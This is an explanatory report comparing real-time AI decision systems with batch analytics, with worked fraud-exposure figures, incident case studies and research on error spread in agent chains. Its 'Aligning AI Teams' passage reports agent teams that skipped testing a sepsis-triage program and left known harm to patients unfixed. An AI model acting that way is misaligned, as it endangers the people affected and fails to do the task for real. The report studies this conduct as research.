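# Real-time AI decisions in business operations: safety and reliability compared with batch analytics

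## What real-time decision systems are and how they differ from batch analytics

A real-time decision system acts on an incoming event within seconds or less, without a person approving each action. It might refuse a card payment, quote a taxi fare or cut a connection to a company's network. Simple systems apply fixed rules. Many newer ones depend on a machine-learning model, which derives its output from patterns in past examples. Some businesses now use agents for this work, AI systems that plan and carry out several steps with software tools.

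Batch analytics processes accumulated data on a schedule and stores or reports the results before anyone acts on them. A typical example is a retailer's sales forecast that runs on Sunday night and reaches the buyers on Monday morning. Batch and real-time systems can use the same data and even the same model. They differ in the review window, the time between a system's output and its effect, when a person or an automated check can still stop it. The retailer has a night and part of a morning to review the forecast, while a card payment leaves only a fraction of a second, which is too short for any person to step in.

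### The path of one payment

The example firm is an invented payment company that handles 50 card payments a second at an average of $60, or 4.32 million payments worth about $259 million a day. It declines 1% of payments. Of all payments, 0.2% are fraudulent, and reports of fraud reach the firm 30 to 90 days later.

When a shopper presses "pay", the shop's website sends the firm a message, called an event, with the card, the amount, the merchant and the time. The firm's software then gathers the features, which are the input values the model uses. Some come straight from the message, such as the amount. Others come from an overnight calculation, such as the card's average spending over the past three months. The most informative features are often the most recent, such as the number of payments the card made in the last hour, and the firm has to keep a running count to have that number ready.

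The model turns the features into a score, which Stripe describes in *Fraud scores explained* as a signal that estimates how likely a transaction is to be fraudulent. Because the score is an estimate, someone has to choose the threshold above which the firm refuses a payment. The firm in this example has set its threshold so that 1% of payments score above it. This shopper's payment scores low, so the firm approves it and the shop shows a confirmation page. The whole process takes about a tenth of a second.

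At the chosen threshold, the firm declines 43,200 payments a day but receives only 8,640 fraudulent ones. Even if it caught every fraud, four in five of the payments it declined would be genuine.

The firm also logs the feature values at that moment, the score, the model version, the threshold and the action. It cannot rebuild the feature values later, because the count for "the last hour" will have changed. Weeks afterwards, the cardholder may report the charge as fraud. That report is the label, the correct answer for a past decision, and the wait for it is the label delay. Fraudsters can change their methods in the meantime. Engineers call this drift, a change over time in the inputs or in how inputs relate to outcomes.

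### The same model overnight

The firm could instead run the same model as a batch job. At 2 a.m., the job would read the previous day's 4.32 million payments from a database, score them and list the 1,000 riskiest. Five analysts would start on the list at 9 a.m., phoning cardholders, freezing cards and arranging refunds. At two minutes per payment, this would take them most of the day.

They cannot prevent any of yesterday's fraud, since the payments went through and some of the goods have shipped. They can only stop a stolen card from being used for a second day. In exchange, the firm has seven hours before the job's output takes effect. An engineer can rerun a job that failed halfway before nine, the job can wait for a late data feed, and the analysts can throw away a list that is plainly wrong, such as one that includes every payment from one airline.

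A firm that trains its model on overnight data and then runs it live often ends up with two separate programs that compute the same feature. Only one of them may count refunded payments, for example. This difference between the training and live computations is called training-serving skew, and a purely overnight system largely avoids it.

### Predicting live, learning live and acting without review

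People use "real-time AI" for three properties that do not have to go together. A system predicts live if it computes its output when the event arrives. It learns live if each new event or small group of events updates the model. It acts without review if its output takes effect before anyone has reviewed it.

Many systems make predictions in real time, but far fewer learn in real time. Stripe, a payment processor whose Radar product scores payments as they happen, was advertising in 2021 that it could retrain its models every day. Daily retraining is still a scheduled job, and it leaves time to test the new model before it scores any payments. Around 2020, the Chinese social network Weibo had a ten-minute cycle from learning to putting the updated model into service. Such frequent updates suit recommendation because a click supplies the label immediately. The example firm could also retrain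 every ten minutes, but it would have no confirmed frauds from the past month to learn from.

Whether a system acts without review depends on neither. A nightly job that suspends every account above a certain score while the staff are asleep has no review window, so it falls outside batch analytics as defined above and needs much the same safeguards as a live system. A live system, by contrast, can hold a score for a person to review. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, lists JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater among the institutions that do not let AI decide trades by itself. Engineers can also run a new model on live inputs without acting on its outputs, which is called a shadow test.

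| Arrangement | Predicts live | Learns live | Acts without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card payment at the example firm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overnight list for analysts | No | No | No |
| Nightly job that suspends accounts | No | No | Yes |
| Trading model whose proposals wait for a trader | Yes | No | No |
| News feed that updates its model within minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last column matters most for safety. Live prediction makes the system harder to engineer and live learning makes it harder to test, but a person who can still reject a decision limits the damage from both.

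### What changes when the review window closes

Errors take effect at once, and they go on taking effect until something stops them. The time to stop is the time from the first wrong decision until wrong decisions cease. It enters directly into exposure, the harm a fault can do before it is stopped:

exposure = decisions per second × share made wrong × cost of each × time to stop

If a broken feature made the example firm wrongly refuse one payment in ten, that would be 5 payments a second, worth $300. If the engineers took ten minutes to stop it, the firm would refuse 3,000 payments worth $180,000. The actual loss would be smaller, since many shoppers will try again with another card. In the overnight version, the same fault would raise the number of payments above the threshold from about 43,000 to about 475,000. An analyst would see the total at nine o'clock and call an engineer, and no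 customer would have noticed.

A live system must handle missing data immediately. If the running count of recent payments fails to arrive, for example, the system has a few hundredths of a second to act, and doing nothing leaves the shopper waiting at the checkout. The firm therefore has to choose a fallback beforehand for when the model is unavailable or stopped. The system can allow everything (fail open), refuse everything (fail closed), use the last good version (fail stale) or apply a simpler rule, such as approving anything under $100. At the example firm, failing open lets through all incoming fraud, about $6 a second or $360 a minute, while failing closed refuses $3,000 of sales a second. Failing open is clearly cheaper for this firm, but the cheaper choice would not be obvious for a system that guards a bank's transfers.

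A real-time decision has to arrive in time to be used. If a shop's website times out after two seconds, even a perfect score is useless after three. Shorter delays can also reduce usage and sales. Google found in 2009 experiments that an extra 100 to 400 milliseconds cut daily searches per user by 0.2% to 0.6%, and Booking.com found in 2019 that a 30% rise in response time reduced conversion, the share of visitors who go on to book, by about 0.5%. An overnight batch job can usually finish an hour late without harm.

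Checks on individual decisions must be automatic. If a person took one minute to check each payment, the example firm would need 3,000 reviewers working at all times. Checking only the refusals would take 30, which a firm could afford, but shoppers would not wait for the review. The main automatic check is the automatic stop, a rule outside the model that halts or restricts the model's actions when a measurement crosses a limit. For example, the firm might switch to its fallback whenever refusals exceed 3% over a minute.

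In a real-time system, people exercise judgement earlier than in batch analytics. They choose the threshold, run the shadow test and then make a canary release, which lets a new version decide a small share of live cases before the rest. Human judgement also goes into the assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people who approve a live system have to be right, or nearly right, in advance, because they cannot correct a bad model's output row by row, as an analyst can with a batch list.

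### Where businesses use them

Payments are the best-documented case. FF News, in *Stripe Radar Now Protects ACH and SEPA Payments From Fraud* (2025), reported that Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, and that Stripe had extended it from cards to American and European bank payments. Fraud fell for its users by an average of 42% on the European payments and 20% on the American ones. Under the terms in Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a business is still ultimately responsible for the payments it accepts, including those that later prove fraudulent.

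Radar correctly judges 99.9% of legitimate payments, according to ByteByteGo's *How Stripe Detects Fraudulent Transactions Within 100 ms*. Because only about one online payment in a thousand is fraudulent, Radar misjudges roughly as many legitimate payments as there are fraudulent ones. The example firm refuses at least eight legitimate payments in a thousand, compared with about one in a thousand for Radar. The 99.9% figure doesn't measure how much fraud Radar catches, since a system that approved every payment would score 100%.

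A ride-hailing company quotes a fare when the customer asks, based on how many drivers are free nearby and how many people want rides. A price list from the night before would not reflect a rainstorm that started at six. A food-delivery company combines old and new data to estimate an arrival time. A restaurant's average preparation time can come from an overnight job, but data on its open orders and on the couriers free over the next half hour has to be current. Errors in pricing and delivery tend to be small and numerous, such as a fare slightly too high or a courier sent slightly too early, so they can go on longer before anyone complains.

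Network security is closer to payments, because a filter has to block hostile traffic while the connection is open. A report the next morning can help investigators, but it can't stop the intrusion. The filter's mistakes also have more abrupt effects than a bad fare, because blocking a legitimate customer's address cuts off everything that customer does.

An AI agent can respond to a single event with a series of actions, each building on the one before. An agent that handles a complaint, for example, may look up the order, issue a refund and write to the customer. *The Mills Review*, from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes financial firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

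### How many business systems decide without a person

The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed 196 firms for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), and 105 of them answered detailed questions about agents. Eighty percent had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy, as DIGIT reported in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026).

The 2% figure covers only some real-time decision systems. In the same survey, 46% of firms had agents that can carry out actions within preset rules. An agent that refunds any complaint under £50 without human review fits that description, and it is a real-time decision system. The survey also found that 22% had agents that need approval for certain actions, which suggests that these agents take other actions without it. Firms could report several kinds of agent, so the shares can't be added together, but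 close to half is a fairer estimate than 2% for firms that let some agent act within limits. Firms are far more careful with money. No more than 9% expected to use agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms, or 58% of the total, gave them autonomy, according to a June 2026 report cited by CIO Dive. The choice of definition probably also explains why this seems to contradict the Bank's figure, since "autonomy" here presumably includes agents that follow preset rules.

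The picture is similar across industries. In the survey behind the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 13% of 418 IT and security professionals reported fully autonomous agents, and another 53% reported agents that act alone on low-risk tasks and refer the rest to a person. Token Security, which sells products for controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. The finding in the title is also a reason to doubt these figures, because people who keep discovering agents they did not know about cannot say with much confidence how autonomous their agents are.

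Other research counts agents' actions instead of firms. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, examined agents' tool calls, each of which is a single use of a piece of software. According to Cosmic's account of the results, 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop, leaving about a quarter with no apparent human involvement, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. But half of the calls came from software engineering and only 4% from finance and accounting, so the shares in business operations could be quite different. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, found in a survey that people verify a similar share of agents' decisions, 69%.

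All of these figures leave out ordinary fraud models, which are not agents but have been refusing payments by themselves for years. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 57% of financial firms were using AI for fraud detection, at least as a pilot. The Bank of England's previous survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), covered every kind of AI, and firms reported some automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses and fully autonomous decisions in 2%. But the survey counted uses, not decisions, so a model that decides on 4.32 million payments a day counts the same as a tool that sorts a department's mail. Weighted by number of decisions, the share that no person sees would be much larger.

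## Deciding whether a decision should be made in real time

Before a firm lets a system make a given kind of decision in real time, it should estimate what it would lose by waiting, how much harm one wrong decision would do, how fully it could reverse that decision, and how much harm a fault could do before someone stops it. The example firm approves shoppers' payments and also pays merchants the money from their sales, and the estimates for these two kinds of decision are very different.

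### What waiting costs

At the checkout, losses from delay rise steeply within seconds because shoppers leave. Without real-time decisions, the firm would have to approve every payment and look for fraud the next morning. All 8,640 fraudulent payments a day, worth $518,400 in total, would go through.

Suppose the live model catches half of the fraudulent payments, which saves $259,200 a day. The other 38,880 payments it declines are genuine. Many of those shoppers pay with another card, so the firm puts the average cost of a wrong decline at $5, or $194,400 a day. Deciding live then saves a net $64,800 a day, or about $24 million a year.

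That result depends heavily on how much fraud the model catches. If it caught 40%, the gain would fall to $8,640 a day, and below about 38% the firm would do better to approve everything. A firm should do this calculation before it considers faults, since some live models lose money even when they work as designed.

A short delay matters less for merchant payouts. If a $40,000 payout arrives a day late, the merchant loses about $5.50 in interest, at 5% a year. A merchant short of cash might lose more, but hardly anyone would notice an hour's delay.

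### What a wrong decision costs and how far the firm can undo it

At the checkout, declining a genuine payment costs $5 and approving a fraudulent one costs $60. If p is the probability that a payment is fraudulent, declining it costs less on average when 60p is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p is above 1 in 13. For payouts, the expensive mistake is sending $40,000 to a thief who has changed the merchant's bank details.

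The harm a mistake does also depends on how drastic the action is. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) against Wells Fargo, a large American bank, from at least 2011 to October 2016 the bank typically froze all of a customer's accounts when an automated system flagged a deposit as possibly fraudulent. Customers could not reach their money for at least two weeks on average, and the bank had to pay more than $160 million to over a million of them. It later began to hold only the suspect deposit where that was enough. A narrower action like this makes every false alarm less harmful, even if the model is no more accurate.

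Some decisions are reversible for one party and final for another. In a Polish case, a fraudster tricked a bank customer into entering her login details on a fake website and took about €700. The bank refused a refund, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026) that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, unless it reasonably suspects the customer of fraud and gives the authorities its grounds. The bank can claim the money back later if it proves the customer was grossly negligent, but it bears the loss until it recovers the money from someone.

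That rule may not last. Under the agreed text of the EU's new Payment Services Regulation (Council of the European Union, 2026), a bank with objective reasons to suspect gross negligence would have 15 business days to investigate before granting or refusing a refund. The European Parliament is due to vote on the text on 14 December 2026, and most of it would apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). A firm that assumes its mistakes cost little because customers get refunds should check who pays for those refunds.

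### What a fault could cost before someone stops it

The daily sums above already include ordinary errors. Exposure is the extra harm from a fault, which the firm can calculate in advance for any fault it can imagine.

Suppose a broken feature makes the model decline 5% of good payments. At 50 good payments a second, that is 2.5 wrong declines a second, or 9,000 an hour. At $5 each, the fault costs $45,000 an hour. If the firm stops it after ten minutes, it causes 1,500 wrong declines and costs $7,500.

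In a nightly run over the day's 4.32 million payments, the same fault would flag about 216,000 good ones. If an engineer notices the errors before the firm releases the results, correcting them takes a morning's work and a rerun. But if the results go straight to a program that blocks cards, all 216,000 errors take effect at once.

| Arrangement | Wrong decisions that take effect | Cost at $5 each |
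|---|---|---|
| Live, stopped in ten minutes | 1,500 | $7,500 |
| Live, stopped in an hour | 9,000 | $45,000 |
| Nightly, caught before release | 0 | $0 |
| Nightly, released unchecked | 216,000 | $1,080,000 |

The last figure is probably too low, since a blocked card is a bigger nuisance than one declined payment. Even with that figure, if the morning check misses one fault in ten, the nightly run costs $108,000 per fault on average, more than a live system that takes two hours to stop. The check would have to catch more than 99.3% of such faults to beat a live system that stops in ten minutes, or 96% to beat one that takes an hour.

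A sixfold jump in flagged payments is easy to spot, so a check might well reach those levels for this fault. It would do worse on a fault that adds only a few percent, but an automatic stop on a live system would also do poorly there. These calculations assume that one fault does not cause others.

It is fairly clear that deciding live is worthwhile for the checkout, because the 5% fault would have to run for about 525 hours a year to cancel the $24 million gain. For payouts, a fault that sent 100 payments of $40,000 to the wrong accounts could lose $4 million, while paying those merchants a day sooner would have saved them $550.

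### Options between live and overnight

Many decisions need a quick answer but can take effect more slowly, or need fresh data for only part of the calculation. Several arrangements between a fully live system and a nightly batch can suit these decisions.

A firm can compute scores ahead of time and look them up live. For example, an overnight job could give every merchant a risk score, and an engineer could compare the new table with yesterday's before releasing it. At checkout, the software would only read the score from the table. This works best when the inputs change slowly and the firm knows in advance which cases will come up. It works badly when the useful information is minutes old, because a table from 2 a.m. contains nothing about a card stolen at noon. In that case, the firm could still use the merchant score as one feature in its live model.

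Provisional approval lets the customer proceed while the firm keeps the power to cancel. A shop can confirm an order at once and send the parcel four hours later, which gives human reviewers, who would be too slow at the checkout, enough time to check it. This option works best when the costly step comes after the approval. It does not help with a download or a concert ticket that the buyer receives immediately.

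A short hold delays only the suspicious cases. Suppose the firm holds a $40,000 payout for a day whenever a merchant's bank details have just changed, and phones the merchant on a number already on file. Each hold costs $5.50. If the call always exposes a fraud, the hold pays for itself when more than about 1 in 7,300 of these payouts is fraudulent, before counting the analyst's time. Declining a shopper's payment requires a 1 in 13 chance of fraud, so the firm can hold large payouts on much weaker evidence.

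The Council of the European Union's text of the new EU payment rules would require a payer's bank to suspend a transfer if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud. The bank would normally also have to ask the payer for any information it needs to resolve the suspicion. An unusual payment alone would not justify suspicion.

Delayed effect suits large or irreversible actions, and the delay applies to every action of a given kind, whether or not a model flags it. Under the same text, a customer who raises a spending limit remotely would wait four hours by default before the new limit applies. The customer could shorten the delay or turn it off, but that change would also be delayed. Otherwise, a fraudster on the phone could talk the victim through turning it off. Because the delay doesn't depend on detection, it also protects against types of fraud that were not in the model's training data.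 Honest customers have to wait too, so it is a poor fit for anything people do every day.

One firm can use all of these for different cases. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) reports advice from Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells decision software to banks and insurers. In his example, routine insurance claims go through automatically and unusual ones go to a person. He said firms often begin with a narrow group of simple cases and widen it as the system proves accurate. He also warned against judging the system by the share of cases that need no person, since that share can rise while the system approves bad loans. His warning is more credible because he sells automation.

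### When the law sets the speed

For some bank transfers, the law already limits how long the decision can take. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024), the Instant Payments Regulation, requires banks to move an instant transfer in euros from the payer's bank to the payee's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Euro-area banks had to be able to receive such transfers by 9 January 2025 and send them by 9 October 2025. If the payer's bank has no confirmation after ten seconds, it must put the money back in the payer's account, so the system fails closed.

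The time limit on instant transfers forced a change in sanctions screening. Many banks used to compare the payer and payee of each transfer with the names of people whose assets the EU had frozen. This flagged a very large number of transfers, most of them false matches. Employees had time to clear a false match on an ordinary transfer but not on an instant one, so banks rejected the instant payment.

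The regulation bans this check during an instant transfer. Banks must instead compare their own customers with the EU's asset-freeze lists at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists. Screening ahead of time works because the lists change much more slowly than payments arrive, but each bank now depends on the other bank in the transfer to have screened its customers properly. RedCompass Labs, a payments consultancy, notes in *5 things to know about the Instant Payments Regulation Q&A update* that banks may still have to check payments in real time against other lists, such as those of the United Nations.

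Fraud checks could not move to a daily schedule, because the evidence is often in the payment itself. Lawmakers moved one check to just before the ten seconds begin. Before a customer can authorise a transfer, the bank must check whether the name and account number they entered match, and warn them if they don't. The customer can still go ahead. If the bank doesn't check properly and the money goes to the wrong account as a result, it must refund the customer.

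The rest of the fraud check has to fit inside the ten seconds. The planned Payment Services Regulation would allow for this limit by exempting instant transfers from the bank's duty to contact the payer about a suspended payment. The bank would have to decide from the data it has. The payee's bank could also refuse the money, but only within the same ten seconds, and in practice software makes both decisions.

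It is too early to tell whether the speed of instant transfers has increased fraud. European Business Magazine's *Europe's €4.2 Billion Fraud Problem* suggests that the regulation may be making fraud worse, and cites official figures showing that credit-transfer fraud rose 24% to €2.5 billion in 2024. But banks didn't have to offer instant transfers until 2025, so the regulation can't explain that rise. The exposure formula gives a better reason for concern. The industry's scheme for instant transfers used to have a standard cap of €100,000, and the regulation has no such cap, so a single wrong approval can now cost much more.

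Lawmakers seem to have reconsidered removing every delay. Under the 2024 regulation, customers were meant to be able to lift their own limits on instant transfers immediately, but the new four-hour delay would override that.

A business can also choose a slower transfer. The European Commission's *Q&As on IPR implementation* (2024) confirms that customers can still choose an ordinary transfer where their bank offers both kinds. Some banks also offer a "non time critical" transfer, which normally goes through at once but does not fail if it takes longer than ten seconds. If the example firm paid its merchants in euros, either option would leave more time for checks than an instant transfer.

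### Is the slower system safer?

Batch analytics gives a business time to catch mistakes, but the business can still miss them, as Wells Fargo did for years. The bank used a software tool to work out whether borrowers who had fallen behind on their mortgages qualified for easier terms, called a loan modification. The tool applied a formula and was neither a live system nor a machine-learning model. Because a foreclosure takes months, the bank had time to catch a wrong refusal before the borrower lost their home.

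The formula overstated attorneys' fees, which made some qualified borrowers appear not to qualify. According to the bank's account, reported by Fortune (2018), the error lasted from 15 March 2010 to 30 April 2018. The bank wrongly refused or failed to offer help in 870 cases, and about 545 of those borrowers lost their homes. Three months earlier, the bank had reported 625 cases and 400 lost homes. The figures rose because a wider internal review found a related error that had continued after the first was corrected in October 2015, according to WFAE (2018), a North Carolina radio station.

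The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau later found that Wells Fargo had known about the problem since late 2013. Staff reviewed it at the time and concluded that it did not stop borrowers from getting modifications. The bank tried to correct the fee calculation, but discovered in March 2018 that the correction had not worked. By the time of the Bureau's order in December 2022, the bank was paying about $77.2 million to some 3,200 mortgage accounts. This group is much larger than the 870, probably because it includes wrong outcomes other than refused modifications. The bank consented to the order without admitting the findings.

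The 3,200 accounts work out to about one a day over eight years, at an average of $24,000 each. The example firm's 5% fault makes 2.5 mistakes a second, but it would have to run for more than 70 days to cost as much in total. Long before that, thousands of shoppers would have complained. A borrower who is refused cannot easily tell that the attorneys' fees in the calculation are wrong, and one extra refusal a day would be hard to notice in a large bank's totals.

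A review window protects people only if someone uses it well. Wells Fargo's staff looked in 2013 but misjudged the harm, and the bank went more than four years without establishing that its correction had failed. A better check would have been to rerun a sample of refused applications with the correct fees, see whether any decisions changed, and repeat the test after the repair. A firm that chooses batch processing for safety needs to name the person who runs that kind of check and hold back the results until it is done.

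## Tracing how one error spreads

The exposure calculations so far don't account for a fault spreading from where it starts. A fault can repeat thousands of times before anyone reacts, affect every decision that depends on the same component, pass from one system into the next, or change the data behind later decisions. Each mechanism needs a different safeguard, so a firm should find out which mechanisms its system allows before the system goes live.

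### Repetition at machine speed

Software can repeat a mistake thousands of times a second, while a clerk who misreads an instruction makes only a few mistakes before a colleague notices. On 1 August 2012, a repeated software error cost the American broker Knight Capital more than $460 million.

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had used a running count of the shares traded to stop sending orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not retest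 Power Peg. If switched on, Power Peg would now keep sending orders indefinitely.

In July 2012, Knight wrote new router code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to open on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, because Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check.

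The first signs came before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

When trading began at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received this information. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 trades per second.

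Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It eventually lost about $10 million for every minute the fault lasted. The fault also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

Senior staff saw the positions building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after they had happened, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted trades collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked the limit or the tool to the software that sent orders, so orders continued after the account exceeded the limit. The account also held positions from other sources, which made the cause harder to find.

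Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. New orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well, which made the problem worse.

Knight had missed a warning ten months before its 2012 loss. In October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether another one could send wrong orders for a different reason. After the 2012 loss, it agreed to pay a $12 million penalty. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of their automated orders.

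The router followed fixed rules and used no AI. But a firm can just as easily leave an old AI model on one server, and going back to an earlier model can be just as dangerous. Suppose the example firm changes "payments in the last hour" to leave out refunded payments, and trains a new model on the new definition. If it later restores the old model but keeps the new definition, the old model will misread some cards. An AI fault may also be harder to notice than Knight's, because a model that approves slightly too much fraud produces no single result as plainly wrong as 19,000 trades for one order.

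### A component many decisions share

If one of ten servers at the example firm has a fault, about 5 payments a second pass through that server. If the fault is in the running count of recent payments that all ten servers read, it affects all 50.

Google Cloud, which rents computing power to other businesses, had a failure of this kind on 12 June 2025. ThousandEyes (2025), a network-monitoring company, traced it to a policy change that contained blank fields. The system that checks requests against those policies crashed because its code could not handle the blanks. Google had released that code one region at a time, but nothing during the rollout triggered the faulty part. The policy data then reached every region within seconds. A staged release of code gives little protection if the data it reads goes everywhere at once, as Cloudflare also found with a faulty data file in November 2025.

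Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, measured how a shared error affected teams of AI agents that answered questions using several Wikipedia articles. They placed a factual error in the input given to all the agents or to just one. The shared error cut accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, while the error given to one agent cut it by about 2 to 4. The largest model was the most accurate without errors, but its teams still lost 21 to 33 points when the error was shared.

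Safeguards can share components with the systems they protect. If the example firm's fallback rule reads the same running count as the model, a fault in the count disables both. Two AI models can also have similar weaknesses even when they come from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the models' errors, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

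If two checks each miss 5% of bad outputs and their misses are independent, both miss 1 in 400 bad outputs (0.05 × 0.05). If the misses have a correlation of 0.78, both miss about 4%, or 1 in 25. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) cautions that models may fail together because some questions are hard, rather than because the models depend on each other. For a firm that uses the second model as a check, the rate of shared misses is the same either way. The firm would do better to add a check that uses different information, such as a comparison of today's refusals with last week's.

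### Chains

In a chain, one system's output is the next one's input. Take an agent that reads a customer's complaint, finds the order, checks the refund rules, calculates the amount and sends the money. If each of the five steps is 99% correct and errors are independent, the share of complaints with no error is

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.951, or 95.1%

A firm with 10,000 complaints a day would make at least one mistake on about 490 of them.

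Independence means that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another, which is rarely true of real steps. Suppose each step fails on 1% of all complaints. If every step failed on the same 1%, perhaps those in a language the agent handles badly, 99% of complaints would go through without an error. If no two steps ever failed on the same complaint, 95% would. So 95.1% is close to the worst case, provided that each step is 99% correct inside the chain.

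A step may be less accurate in live use than in testing, because engineers often test it on correct inputs, while the live step receives whatever the previous one produced. If accuracy fell by one percentage point at each step, from 99% at the first to 95% at the fifth, only 85.8% of complaints would be free of errors. A step can also do harm while working correctly. If the agent has found the wrong order, it can calculate the refund for that order correctly, and nothing about the calculation will look odd.

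Language models can also become less accurate as a task gets longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them look up one word per turn and add its number to a running total. A model that was 99% accurate at every step would have about an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99 ≈ 69). The best model tested almost always got the first step right, but its chance of a perfect run fell below 50% within 15 steps.

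Part of the decline came from the models' own mistakes. When the researchers put more wrong totals into the history, the models made more errors on later turns. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, and GPT-5 could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. Current models are newer still, so the 15-step result is probably too pessimistic for them. However, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that extra blocks of text damaged a model's own running counter far more than its work on individual steps. An important total is therefore safer in a database than in the model's own text.

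An error can become harder to detect as it moves along a chain of agents. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) built a chain of four agents that extracted figures from company filings, calculated changes, wrote a report and reviewed it. They planted 346 wrong numbers after the first step. In their example, a false cost figure for Boeing becomes a percentage increase, then a sentence about "significant cost headwinds", and finally part of a report that the reviewer approves. GPT-4o, checking without the original documents, detected 72.0% of the errors after the first step but only 50.9% after the last.

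In a second experiment, 58.4% of the planted errors survived when an automatic check ran only at the end, compared with 16.2% when it ran after every handoff. The check at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the errors. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of checking early, because the checks between agents passed on corrections while the final check could only report a problem. A real firm could hold back a report that the final check flagged. The checks also had reference figures to compare against, which many businesses lack. Still, a wrong number is easier to compare with its source before someone turns it into a sentence.

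Adding more agents does not guarantee that one of them will catch the error. In *From Spark to Fire* (2026), an error planted in the first agent's instructions spread to every agent in five of the six frameworks tested, including some with dedicated reviewers. This was a severe test, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) found that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately without checking one another, and 4.4-fold when a central agent coordinated them. Teams did much better than single agents on financial analysis that they could divide into separate parts, but 39% to 70% worse on planning tasks in which each step depended on the last.

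In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why teams of agents can act less safely than one agent. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers told them to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep costs below a level that made this impossible. They gave the task either to a single agent or to a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model.

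With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's programs caught sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it harmed patients, and to attempt a fix once they had discovered the harm. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. In a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the same differences in behaviour explained the results less well.

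Group chats and mutual reviews did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements first. The study covered only Claude models, and its agents built software or wrote consulting proposals rather than making live business decisions. But a firm that divides a decision among several agents could easily have the same problem, where each agent checks its own step but none checks the final result.

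### Feedback

In a feedback loop, a decision changes the input to a later decision. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) reproduces a post by the biologist Michael Eisen, who watched two booksellers' automatic pricing rules drive up the price of an out-of-print textbook. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's. A few hours later, the second seller set its own at 1.270589 times the first seller's new price. Each round therefore multiplied the price by

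0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268

The price rose by about 27% a day, doubling roughly every three days. When Eisen's lab noticed, the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91, while used copies on the same page started at $35.54. The more expensive new copy peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April 2011. The next day, the first seller cut its price to $106.23, and the second then cut its price to $134.97. If the price had started at around $135, it would have taken about 51 days to reach its peak.

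Each rule made some sense by itself. The first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that the second charged more because it didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy to fill an order. The price grew because the two factors multiplied to more than 1. If the second seller's factor had been below about 1.0017, the price would have fallen.

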